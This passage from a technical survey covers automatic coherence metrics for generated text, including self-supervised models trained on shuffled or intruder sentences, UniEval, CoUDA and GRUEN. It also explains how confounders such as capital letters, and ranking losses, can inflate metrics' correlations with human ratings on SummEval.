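Chen and Eger also tested DiscoScore on RealSumm, where the ratings measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers. DiscoScore's Pearson correlation with these ratings was -0.07 for systems and -0.20 for individual summaries, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 for ROUGE. A summary can cover the right content in a bad order, so these results don't show that DiscoScore fails to measure coherence. But they are evidence against using it as a general measure of summary quality, despite its good results for all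 four qualities on SummEval.

In another experiment, each metric scored two versions of a reference. One was a paraphrase with the same meaning, which the researchers usually made by translating the reference into German and back. The other was a near-copy with an error, such as a different number, an added negation or a replaced name. DiscoScore gave the paraphrase the higher score only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the F-score version of BARTScore did so 79% of the time.

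For example, if the last sentence of the bridge text becomes "The bridge reopened in November", the candidate no longer shares the noun "October" with the reference, so DS-Focus leaves it out of the comparison. The other seven nouns keep almost the same context, so the distance stays close to 0. An accurate paraphrase gets a larger distance because it changes the context of many nouns and may mention some of them more or less often. None of the errors in the experiment involved reordering sentences, but the result is a good reason not to rely on DiscoScore for checking facts.

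## Can a metric learn coherence from deliberately damaged text?

DiscoScore measures features that its designers chose by hand. Given enough coherent and incoherent texts, a learning algorithm can instead find the features that distinguish them. The resulting metric needs no reference text.

It is hard to get enough rated texts to train a metric. GCDC, for instance, has only 4,800. Researchers therefore use self-supervision, in which the training labels come from the data itself. They treat a text written by a person as coherent, and a copy that a program has edited as incoherent. An edit that deliberately damages a text is called a perturbation. Barzilay and Lapata trained the entity grid this way, using shuffled copies of news reports. A ten-sentence article has more than 3.6 million wrong orders, so a program can make as many incoherent copies as training requires.

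Another common perturbation replaces one sentence with an intruder from a different text:

> The town closed its old bridge in March. Engineers had found cracks in its main beam. The museum will close over the summer for repairs. The bridge reopened in October.

The method assumes that human text is coherent and that the damage resembles the flaws in generated text. The first assumption isn't always true, since experts gave SummEval's original references low ratings. The second has turned out to be the bigger problem.

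### Ranking loss and classification loss

During training, a loss measures how far the model's scores are from what the labels require, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. The traditional choice for coherence is a pairwise ranking loss, which compares an original text *D*⁺ with its own damaged copy *D*⁻. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, give it as

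$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ m - f(D^+) + f(D^-)\big)$$

where *f* is the model's score and *m* is a margin. The loss is 0 once the original beats its copy by at least *m*.

Suppose the margin is 1, and a model scores the bridge text 3 and its scrambled copy 1. It scores an article about a railway 9 and a shuffled copy of that article 7. Both pairs have a loss of 0, even though the shuffled railway article scores higher than the well-ordered bridge text. The ranking loss never compares those two texts, so it doesn't constrain which one scores higher.

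A classification loss does. The model turns each score into a probability *p* that the text is coherent, and the loss for an original and its copy is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log p(D^+) - \log\big(1 - p(D^-)\big)$$

The usual conversion, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−f</sup>), turns a score of 7 into a probability of 0.999. The shuffled railway article alone then adds 7.0 to the loss, so training pushes its score down. Every original should end up with a probability near 1 and every damaged copy near 0, whatever the text is about.

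An article and its shuffled copy contain the same words, but the summaries a metric has to compare vary in length and content. Steen and Markert tested whether this matters by comparing human-written summaries with shuffled versions of other summaries. One model with a ranking loss did very poorly, especially when the intact summary was long, and another favoured longer texts even when they were shuffled. A classifier trained on shuffled text had neither problem.

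A classifier isn't trained to distinguish degrees of incoherence, because a text with one misplaced sentence and a completely shuffled text both have the label 0. People rate coherence on a scale with several levels, and a classifier can match their ratings only if its probabilities happen to fall in the same order.

### The shuffle test

Telling an original text from its shuffled copy, called the shuffle test, is also a popular way to evaluate coherence models. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, successive models raised the best result to about 93% by 2019. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) trained RoBERTa-large on the task for ten minutes on one graphics processor and reached 97.8%.

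They took this as a reason to distrust the test. They thought the model had probably learned to recognise shuffling rather than judge coherence. For example, a news article rarely opens with "He also said", so a model could identify many shuffled copies from the first sentence alone.

Their remedy is to test only models that have never trained on shuffled text. They used the language model GPT-2 to calculate the probability of the original and shuffled versions of each document, and took the less probable version to be the shuffled one. The medium-sized GPT-2 was right for 91.2% of the *Wall Street Journal* articles, 98.6% of a set of American legislative bills and 88.9% of a set of Reddit posts. But accuracy varied erratically between models. On the newspaper articles, the smallest GPT-2 got 47.2% and a larger one 73.2%.

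Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences while keeping the order within each block. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling blocks of five can change at most three of the 19 neighbouring pairs. Most of the text stays locally coherent, so a reader has to notice that the blocks are in the wrong order.

| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
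| People, newspaper articles | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2, newspaper articles | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, legislative bills | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit posts | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

The paper summarises this as a fall from about 94% to 78% for the model, while people stay around 95%. But the 78% is an average over all three kinds of text, and people read only the newspaper articles, where the gap at the largest block size is about nine points. The Reddit result is more worrying because GPT-2 ends up close to chance, but without human results for those posts we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the model.

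### Testing on translations and summaries

A model that has learned to detect shuffling rather than judge coherence should do badly on text that nobody has shuffled. In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2021) tested five models trained on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles. The newest was UNC, a neural model from 2019 that held the record on the shuffle test before RoBERTa.

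In one experiment, each model scored 20,680 pairs of translations, each pair made up of a human and a machine translation of the same news article. The human translation should usually score higher, since three people who ranked translations of 100 passages in a small study mostly agreed that the human version was the most coherent. Two further experiments compared the models' rankings of summaries with people's, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement. One set of summaries came from neural systems that write their own sentences, and the other from an older dataset of mostly extractive summaries.

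| Model | Shuffle test | Prefers human translation | Agreement, neural summaries | Agreement, older summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5% | 49.3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| UNC | 93.2% | 43.4% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The models rank in almost exactly the reverse order on translations. Kendall's tau between the first two columns of results is -0.8, although five models are too few to establish a rule. UNC, the best at detecting shuffled text, preferred the machine translation more often than the human one. The agreement figures for neural summaries are the least certain, because they come from only 60 pairs and two raters.

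Mohiuddin and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor results on translations. Translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence, so they keep the original sentence order. Their mistakes are in other areas, such as the links between consecutive sentences, and a model doesn't learn about those from shuffled articles.

The models also performed poorly on small changes in order. When only one group of three sentences in a long article was out of order, UNC chose the original 67.3% of the time.

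UNC did better on translations when it was trained instead on pairs of human and machine translations from earlier years. It then scored the human version higher 77.4% of the time. But human and machine translations differ in many ways besides coherence, so it may have learned to recognise machine translation in general. Its agreement with people's rankings of the machine translations rose much less, from 0.78 to 0.83.

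### More and harder examples

Jwalapuram and colleagues kept the shuffled articles but changed the model to XLNet, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They also improved the training in three steps.

The first version uses the ranking loss, with one shuffled copy at a time. The second compares each original with five shuffled copies at once. Without a margin term, this contrastive loss is

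$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(D^+)}}{e^{f(D^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{f(D_j^-)}}$$

If the original scores 2 and all five damaged copies score 0, the loss is 0.52. If one of the copies also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.93. The copies that the model scores highest therefore have the most influence on its training.

The third version deliberately selects such copies. For each article, a program makes 50 shuffled versions, the current model scores them, and the five highest-scoring ones become the training examples. As the model improves, the copies it has to reject get better too. This alone made training unstable, so the researchers added a second, slowly changing copy of the model and a store of 1,000 earlier damaged versions of other articles. The slowly changing copy receives random excerpts of the original article. These additions give the model some training on texts that differ in content and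 length, which ordinary ranking doesn't provide.

All the models in the table below were trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, and guessing would score 50% on every test. In the SummEval test, the model has to pick which of two summaries of the same article experts rated as more coherent. In the story-ending test, it has to pick the plausible ending to a short story over an implausible one.

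| Test | UNC | XLNet, one copy | XLNet, five copies | XLNet, hardest copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled newspaper articles | 94.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| SummEval pairs | 46.3% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Intruders, CNN | 67.2% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Intruders, Wikipedia | 56.0% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| Story endings | 49.4% | 71.8% | 72.8% | 74.6% |

Shuffled articles can evidently teach a model something that carries over to other texts, but most of the improvement comes from XLNet rather than the harder training. On SummEval, XLNet with the ordinary ranking loss beats UNC by more than 18 points. Using five copies adds about two points, and choosing the hardest ones adds 0.3, which is less than the variation between training runs. XLNet itself also needed to be trained on the shuffled articles. Training only the last step, which turns XLNet's output into a score, gave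 an accuracy of 54.9% on SummEval.

The intruder tests in the table come from a dataset that Shen and colleagues published in 2021. A program replaces one sentence with a sentence from another document that shares many words with it, so that the intruder isn't too obvious. The task is to score the intact text higher. Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried these intruders as training data, using the ordinary ranking loss:

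| Training on CNN articles with | CNN intruders | SummEval pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | 97.8% | 57.9% |
| Shuffled sentences | 92.6% | 66.6% |

Training on intruder sentences made the model better at finding them but worse at judging summaries. On longer passages by language models such as GPT-3, this training worked slightly better than training on shuffled text. The researchers suggest that summaries of the same article have similar content and differ more in their organisation, while open-ended text is more likely to go off topic. If that is right, no single kind of damage suits every use.

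Some errors remained hard for the full model to detect. In tests with small changes to a single word or number, it detected every wrong pronoun but only 78% of added or removed negations. One example it missed credited an athlete with "6.7 wins".

### UniEval's yes-or-no question

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, put the problem as a question. Their metric, UniEval, gives a language model called T5 a summary, the source article and the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score depends on how probable the model finds the two possible answers:

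$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Changing the question makes the same model score fluency, consistency or relevance.

For coherence, the positive examples are reference summaries. A program makes each negative example by replacing a sentence in a reference summary with one from a similar summary. Before T5 is given any damaged summaries, it is trained on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from related tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is the opening of a given news article.

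On SummEval, UniEval's text-level Spearman correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was 0.575, compared with 0.448 for BARTScore. When UniEval was trained without the practice questions, its correlation was 0.477, so much of its advantage comes from training that involves no damaged summaries.

In one of the paper's examples, a summary about the footballer Harry Kane jumps from award nominations to a ceremony to an animation. The experts gave it the lowest possible mark for coherence and the highest for fluency. UniEval's scores were 0.04 for coherence and 0.92 for fluency.

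UniEval separates coherence from relevance much less well. The negative examples for relevance are made in almost the same way, except that the program replaces several sentences instead of one. Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate version of the metric for each quality, and compared all of them with the coherence ratings:

| Version trained for | Correlation with coherence ratings |
|---|---|
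| Coherence | 0.546 |
| Relevance | 0.543 |
| Fluency | 0.324 |
| Consistency | 0.176 |

The version for relevance predicts coherence as well as the version for coherence does, as expected, since the two learn from nearly identical damage. The experts' ratings for the two qualities are also closely related, so SummEval hardly penalises a metric that fails to distinguish them.

### How CoUDA damages and scores a text

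In *CoUDA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed one kind of damage for global coherence and another for local coherence. Their positive examples are the first two to five sentences of CNN news articles and Wikipedia articles. They avoided CNN's summaries because these consist of bullet points run together.

A program shuffles a text's sentences to damage its global coherence and replaces a sentence from the middle to damage its local coherence.

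1. A text generator learns to fill gaps. The program removes a sentence and the generator writes a new one from the remaining text.
2. To make the damaged examples, the program hides either everything before the gap or everything after it. The new sentence then fits one side of the text but may not fit the other. Zhu and colleagues call this context truncation.
3. UniEval scores each damaged text, and the program discards those that score below 0.5. This filtering removes examples in which the damage is too obvious.

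For example, if the third sentence of the bridge text is missing and the last is hidden, the generator might write "The council will demolish it next year." That follows naturally from the cracks in the beam, but not from the bridge's reopening in October.

The paper's example is a news story about three cities that want to host the Winter Olympics. It opens with the contest and ends with the Olympic committee confirming that it has received the applications. Given the whole story, the generator wrote that all three cities had submitted bids, which fits the story and so can't serve as an incoherent example. Given only the opening, it wrote that the committee would meet on Wednesday to choose the host. That is plausible as a second sentence, but it conflicts with the later information that the deadline for applications hasn't passed.

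A classifier then trains on the damaged and original texts. It has 233 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models, and is based on ALBERT, a relative of BERT that was already trained to put two pieces of text in order.

To score a text, CoUDA runs the classifier on the whole text to get a global score, *S*<sub>g</sub>. It also runs the classifier on every pair of neighbouring sentences and averages the results to get a local score, *S*<sub>l</sub>. The final score is

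$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,S_g + \lambda\,S_l$$

where λ sets the weight of the local score. Zhu and colleagues use 0.5.

Suppose the classifier gives the scrambled bridge text (a, d, c, b) a global score of 0.30. It gives 0.80 to the first pair, in which the town closes the bridge and the bridge reopens, and 0.40 and 0.60 to the other two. The local score is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3, or 0.60, and the final score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.45. With these invented numbers, the global score indicates the scramble more strongly than the local score does. In the paper's tests, too, the global score agreed better with people's judgments than the local score did, and the combination agreed better than either alone.

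The classifier gets less training for the local score than the name suggests. A two-sentence text has no middle sentence to replace, so the only damaged pairs in training are those in reverse order. The classifier must learn from longer texts to recognise an unrelated or contradictory neighbouring sentence.

### CoUDA's results

Zhu and colleagues compared CoUDA with other metrics on SummEval and on the intruder test. G-Eval, in the table, uses a language model's rating. The SummEval column gives the text-level Spearman correlation with the experts' coherence ratings, calculated for each article and then averaged.

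| Metric | SummEval | Intruders, CNN | Intruders, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoUDA | 0.600 | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | – | – |
| UniEval | 0.567 | 92.0% | 77.3% |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.470 | 82.2% | 58.5% |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 70.7% | 58.8% |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues' model, retrained | 0.446 | 94.2% | 72.1% |
| UNC | 0.188 | 96.4% | 60.5% |

UniEval's figure is slightly lower than in its own paper because Zhu and colleagues didn't give it the source article. When they did, the figure was 0.575 again.

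UNC finds the CNN intruders more reliably than any other metric in the table except CoUDA, yet its correlation with human ratings is by far the lowest. Anyone who saw only the intruder results would choose UNC over UniEval, whose correlation with human ratings is three times as high. UNC's intruder result also depends heavily on the setup. Jwalapuram and colleagues trained UNC on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles and measured only 67.2% on CNN.

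CoUDA beats G-Eval with GPT-4 by only 0.018, or 0.003 when measured by Kendall's tau, and GPT-4 is far behind current language models. The result is impressive for such a small classifier, but it doesn't show that one like it would still beat a language-model judge today.

CoUDA also has the advantage of being tested on text from sources it trained on. Its training text came from CNN and Wikipedia, the two sources of the intruder test, and SummEval's articles come from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. CoUDA's training texts have at most five sentences, and its agreement with people falls on longer summaries, while G-Eval's, using GPT-3.5, stays steady.

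The researchers also retrained the classifier on different kinds of damage to see what each contributes:

| Training damage | SummEval |
|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.563 |
| Intruders from other texts | 0.538 |
| Generated replacements | 0.576 |
| Shuffling and intruders | 0.566 |
| Shuffling and generated replacements | 0.600 |

Adding ordinary intruders to shuffling yields almost no gain, while adding generated replacements yields a gain of 0.037. This supports the idea that the damage should be subtle and of more than one kind.

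The controls on the generator matter even more. Training on generated replacements with neither truncation nor filtering gave a correlation of only 0.302, and truncation accounts for most of the improvement when these controls are added. This is probably because many of the uncontrolled replacements were coherent, so their labels were wrong and the classifier could most easily learn to distinguish human sentences from machine-written ones.

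That shortcut may partly remain, since every replacement comes from the generator and people wrote the original texts. One way to check would be to add texts with a well-fitting generated sentence to the positive examples. If the correlation with human ratings then rose, the classifier had been relying partly on the generator's style.

### Trained metrics since 2024

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a 2025 survey, repeats the warning that success on artificial tasks may not carry over to real output. Researchers still use such tasks. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) scores a story by the average similarity of its neighbouring sentences, and one of its main tests is whether this score can distinguish stories from their shuffled copies.

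A metric can instead be trained on existing human ratings. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* uses the three-level coherence ratings in GCDC and a three-level version of those in CoheSentia. Its programs first find which sentences mention the same things and which relation, such as cause or contrast, connects each sentence to the next. A neural network then processes the sentences together with these links.

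| Model | GCDC | CoheSentia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), no training on ratings | 40.9% | 50.1% |
| Llama-based network, text only | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-based network, text and links | 63.2% | 69.1% |

These are the strongest recent results for a trained coherence model on human labels, and the links clearly help, but the accuracy is still modest. More than half of the CoheSentia stories have the top rating, so always guessing "high" would get over 50%. On GCDC, the experts often disagreed, which limits how well any model can do. Models trained on ratings can also still transfer poorly to other kinds of text. A network trained only on the Enron emails got 53.8% on the other three groups of GCDC texts. The study didn't use SummEval, so its results can't be compared directly with CoUDA's.

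Damaged text can also be used only to test a metric. Liu and colleagues built their 2026 metric, CHORD, on a language model that they didn't train on damaged text. They then tested CHORD on nine kinds of damage, from shuffled sentences to reversed causes. To pass each test, CHORD had to respond more strongly to the damage than to a harmless paraphrase of the same passages. It passed all nine with its standard model. The shuffle and intruder tests don't include a comparison with paraphrases, so a model can pass them just by detecting edits. However, CHORD compares whole collections of texts, so it can't replace CoUDA for scoring a single summary.

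## Does a high correlation show that a metric measures coherence?

A metric can rank text-generation systems much as people do without measuring coherence. Steen and Markert (2022) showed this using SummEval. They compared its expert ratings with nine kinds of reference-free coherence metric and with two rules that were not serious candidates for a metric.

### Two rules that ignore coherence

The first rule counts the capital letters in a summary. Only three of SummEval's 17 systems produce capital letters. The count has a system-level Kendall's tau of 0.42 with the coherence ratings. The best metric in the original SummEval comparison, which counts shared runs of characters, reached 0.40.

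The second rule gives a summary 1 if it came from one of the five systems built on pretrained transformers (language models already trained on large collections of text) and 0 otherwise. Its tau is 0.58.

Three systems use capitals. In the published averages for coherence, BART ranks first, one of two versions of Pegasus ranks fourth, and GPT-2 ranks seventh. If we pair each of them with each of the 14 other systems, the one with capitals has the higher rating in 36 of 42 pairs. The transformer rule does better, putting at least 55 of its 60 pairs in the right order.

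Capital letters are a confounder here because they correlate with coherence in this dataset without being part of it. Confounders arise easily when systems differ greatly in quality. In SummEval, systems' average coherence scores range from 2.28 to 4.18, and most of the best systems are recent ones that share a design and many incidental features. A metric that responds to any of those features will rank these systems roughly correctly but fail on a new set of systems with different features. Counting capitals, for example, would be useless today because nearly every system uses them.

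Both rules also benefit from how this version of tau treats ties. When Steen and Markert broke the ties with random noise, their correlations fell to 0.23 for capitals and 0.37 for transformers. These are still as high as the correlations of many real metrics in the original comparison.

### Comparing summaries by the same system

Steen and Markert propose intra-system correlation as a remedy. For each system, they rank its summaries of different articles once by the human ratings and once by the metric, and calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They average the results over the systems.

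Here is an invented example in which system P uses capitals and system Q doesn't:

| System | Article | People | Uses capitals | Real metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| P | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| P | 3 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Q | 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Nine pairs contain one summary from each system. The capitals rule gets all nine right, while the real metric gets seven, because it scores Q's first summary above two of P's. Within each system, the real metric puts all three summaries in the right order, so its intra-system correlation is 1. The capitals rule gives all three the same score, so it can't rank them.

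On SummEval, with random noise added to break ties, the intra-system correlation was -0.03 for the capitals rule and 0.01 for the transformer rule. A single correlation over all the summaries would not have been this close to zero, because fewer than 6% of the pairs come from the same system.

The method removes only confounders that are constant within a system. It compares summaries of different articles, so features that vary between articles, such as length or topic, could still raise a metric's correlation. It also doesn't test whether a metric can rank systems. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), which calculates correlations within a single system, describes this as a limitation of its own method.

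### How far the correlations fall

Steen and Markert's comparison includes the faithfulness version of BARTScore, the entity graph, and a classifier they trained to recognise shuffled text. They trained one copy on *Wall Street Journal* articles and another on reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail.

It also includes two metrics of general writing quality. Zhu and Bhat (2020) introduced the first in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*. GRUEN combines scores for grammar, repetition and the links between sentences. Xenouleas, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2019) introduced the second, SumQE, in *SUM-QE*. They trained BERT on human ratings of about 4,800 older news summaries to predict five qualities, including structure and coherence.

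The table gives Kendall's tau with the coherence ratings at three levels. The middle column compares different systems' summaries of the same article. Like the intra-system column, it uses the scores of individual summaries, not averages.

| Metric | System level (95% interval) | Same article | Same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Classifier, *Wall Street Journal* | 0.74 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
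| BARTScore | 0.72 (0.42 to 0.89) | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| GRUEN | 0.72 (0.38 to 0.89) | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Classifier, CNN/DailyMail | 0.62 (0.30 to 0.86) | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| SumQE | 0.51 (0.05 to 0.80) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.09 (-0.41 to 0.53) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entity graph | -0.25 (-0.59 to 0.10) | -0.11 | -0.04 |

The human rater is the expert who agreed least with the other two. The experts' ratings weren't fully independent, so these figures are probably a little high.

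Part of the fall from 0.72 to 0.17 comes from averaging over 100 articles, which raises only the system-level correlations. The middle column has no such averaging, so the fall from there to the last column is more informative. Between those two columns, BARTScore's correlation falls by more than half and the CNN/DailyMail classifier's by about a third. Part of that fall would occur even with a good metric, because one system's summaries tend to differ less in quality than summaries by several systems do. But the same effect applies to the human rater, whose correlation falls by only 0.06.

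Steen and Markert also test a baseline that ignores the text of each summary and scores it with the average human rating of the system that wrote it. This baseline correctly identifies the more coherent of two summaries of the same article 73% of the time. The best metric in the study, the CNN/DailyMail classifier, does so 71% of the time.

The choice of level can also change which metric looks best. The *Wall Street Journal* classifier has the highest system-level correlation in the table, but the CNN/DailyMail classifier has the highest intra-system correlation. The system-level intervals overlap so much that they hardly distinguish the top five metrics.

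### Bias matrices

Low intra-system correlation suggests that a metric may be relying on a confounder, but doesn't show which systems the metric favours. Steen and Markert introduced bias matrices to identify them.

Take two systems, one with a higher average human rating than the other. A pair of their summaries is consistent if the better summary comes from the better system, and inverted if it comes from the worse one. For the consistent pairs, the researchers calculate

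$$\tau^{+} = \frac{\text{pairs the metric gets right} - \text{pairs it gets wrong}}{\text{all consistent pairs}}$$

and τ⁻ is the same calculation for the inverted pairs. Both run from -1 to 1. Suppose there are 70 consistent and 30 inverted pairs, and two metrics score them:

| Metric | Consistent, right | Inverted, right | Total right | τ⁺ | τ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 68 | 3 | 71 | 0.94 | -0.80 |
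| Unbiased | 50 | 21 | 71 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Both metrics rank 71 of the 100 pairs correctly, but the biased one almost always scores the better system's summary higher, even when that summary is the worse of the two. A bias matrix shows τ⁺ and τ⁻ for every pair of systems.

In BARTScore's matrix, BART's summaries nearly always score higher than other systems' summaries, even in pairs where people preferred the other summary. This is fairly clearly because BARTScore relies on BART, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own output. BART also has the highest average coherence in SummEval, so this bias raises BARTScore's system-level correlation. Among BART's own summaries, where the bias can't help, BARTScore does significantly worse than the other leading metrics.

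GRUEN also strongly favors BART, although it doesn't use BART itself. Steen and Markert suspect that it rewards BART's good grammar. The CNN/DailyMail version of the classifier only slightly favors BART and Pegasus, and the *Wall Street Journal* version slightly favors GPT-2 and the baseline that copies the article's first three sentences.

### Why GRUEN can't detect shuffling

GRUEN may not measure coherence, despite its correlation of 0.72. In Steen and Markert's test, it distinguished CNN/DailyMail reference summaries from shuffled copies with 50.4% accuracy, no better than guessing. BARTScore's accuracy was 89.6%, and the CNN/DailyMail classifier's was 92.9%.

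The formula explains why. As Zhu and Bhat describe it, GRUEN is the sum of four scores:

- Grammaticality: for each sentence, how probable BERT finds the words, plus the output of a classifier trained on 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not.
- Non-redundancy: a penalty of 0.1 each time two sentences overlap too much by one of four measures, such as the number of words they share.
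- Focus: a penalty of 0.1 for each pair of neighbouring sentences whose similarity in meaning is below 0.05.
- Structure and coherence: the program splits the text in two at every sentence boundary, and a model judges whether the two parts are in the right order.

The last score could detect shuffling, but the designers left it out of the released code, and they confirmed to Steen and Markert that this was deliberate. Zhu and Bhat had found no significant benefit from the score in their own tests. Those tests used ratings of overall quality, grammar, repetition and the amount of editing a summary needed, so they couldn't show whether the score helps with coherence in particular.

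Of the remaining three scores, only focus depends on sentence order, and its threshold is so low that most reorderings won't fall below it. The scrambled bridge text has the same grammaticality and non-redundancy scores as the original. Its total is also the same, unless one of the new pairs of neighbouring sentences falls below the focus threshold.

Steen and Markert also tested the parts of GRUEN separately on SummEval's coherence ratings. The grammar classifier alone had a system-level tau of 0.57, and the redundancy penalty had 0.51. Together they reached 0.71, almost the same as the full metric, although neither uses sentence order. SummEval's weaker systems write ungrammatical and repetitive summaries that are often incoherent as well, so a metric can correlate with the coherence ratings by measuring only grammar and repetition.

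A GRUEN score therefore shouldn't be read as a coherence score, though GRUEN may still be a good metric of writing quality in general. On another dataset, its Spearman correlation with readability ratings of 51 summarisation systems was 0.87.

SumQE is a less clear case. Its training data included coherence ratings, and it identified the original summary 70.7% of the time in the shuffle test, so it responds to order. Its best version had a system-level tau with coherence of 0.47, 0.62 or 0.79, depending on which year's summaries were held out of training. But Xenouleas and colleagues note that the ratings for coherence and focus were highly correlated in those data. A model trained on them could therefore predict the coherence ratings well without learning to distinguish coherence from focus.

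### Why entity and ranking models do poorly

The entity graph and the two entity grids in the study fail for a different reason. They need sentences that mention the same things, and short news summaries often have none. Steen and Markert measured how common this is in three collections:

| Summaries | No shared entity between any two sentences |
|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 28.7% |
| SummEval | 17.8% |
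| DUC 2003 | 1.4% |

Entity methods had agreed well with people on DUC 2003, the older collection. Its summaries repeat entities far more often, so the methods' earlier success doesn't contradict their later failure.

In the shuffle test on CNN/DailyMail references, the entity graph scored the original above the shuffled version only 42.6% of the time. A summary without links between its sentences scores 0 in any order, and such ties probably explain much of the result. The best entity grid reached 60.3%. On full-length news articles, all three methods had exceeded 80%.

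A good result in the shuffle test can come from a confounder. Steen and Markert found one in the released code of the neural entity grid, which feeds a grid of entities and sentences into a neural network. The grid for an original text listed the entities roughly in the order the text mentions them. The code shuffled the sentences to make a copy but didn't update the entity order, so with short texts the network could recognise a copy from that order alone. Steen and Markert randomised the entity order to prevent this.

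After training on CNN/DailyMail, two other neural models, UNC and a newer graph-based model, identified 80.3% and 83.8% of the originals in the shuffle test, but their intra-system correlations on SummEval were only 0.04 and 0.08. Both used a ranking loss, which doesn't make scores comparable between different texts. Steen and Markert recommend a classification loss as a direct fix.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the classifier uses RoBERTa-large while the two ranking models use older and weaker word vectors. The results of Jwalapuram and colleagues help separate the two effects. With *Wall Street Journal* articles as training data, UNC chose the more coherent of two SummEval summaries 44% to 46% of the time across the two studies. XLNet, a stronger language model, reached 65% with an ordinary ranking loss, and Steen and Markert's classifier reached 69%.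 The studies may have chosen their pairs differently, but the figures suggest that most of the improvement comes from the language model.

A classification loss isn't sufficient either. Steen and Markert first tried Laban and colleagues' published RoBERTa classifier, which recognises shuffled newspaper articles almost perfectly. Its scores on SummEval were close to random, for reasons they couldn't determine, so they trained their own classifier.

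### Two results for the entity graph

Zhao and colleagues report a system-level tau of 0.42 between the entity graph and SummEval's coherence ratings, which would make the graph moderately useful. Steen and Markert report -0.25 for the same method and ratings, which is worse than ranking the systems at random.

The most obvious difference is that Zhao and colleagues used 12 systems that write their own sentences, while Steen and Markert used all 17. The choice of systems can greatly change a metric's correlation with human judgements. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses a translation competition in which leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 across all the systems, but sometimes negative ones among the four best. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), the correlations of most metrics swung between positive and negative for groups of four similar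 systems, but were fairly stable for groups of eight.

But the choice of systems can't explain the whole conflict. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 with 12 systems means that 19 of 66 pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of -0.25 with 17 systems means that 85 of 136 are. If the 12 systems had the same scores in both studies, 66 of the 70 pairs that involve an added system would have to be in the wrong order.

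The human ratings rule this out. They place eight or nine of the 12 systems above NEUSUM, one of the added systems, and the rest below it. To get every pair with NEUSUM wrong, the graph would have to rank the better systems below it and the worse ones above it. Every better system would then rank below every worse one, which would put at least 27 pairs among the 12 in the wrong order, but only 19 are. The number of wrong pairs is similarly limited for the other added systems, and the total for all the added systems can't reach 66.

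The two studies must therefore have calculated different scores, and the methods they describe do differ. Zhao and colleagues link any two sentences that share a noun, and average all the entries in the table of links. Steen and Markert wrote their own version, which takes entities and their grammatical roles from a separate program and averages the links per sentence.

The way of averaging alone can reverse a ranking. Take two summaries, one with two sentences and one with four, in which each sentence shares a noun only with the next. Without weights for grammatical roles, the results are:

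| Averaging method | Two sentences | Four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Per sentence | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Over all entries in the table | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/16 = 0.19 |

The first method gives the longer summary a higher score, while the second gives it a lower one. SummEval's systems had no common length limit, so this difference could change how the systems rank, though neither study tests that explanation.

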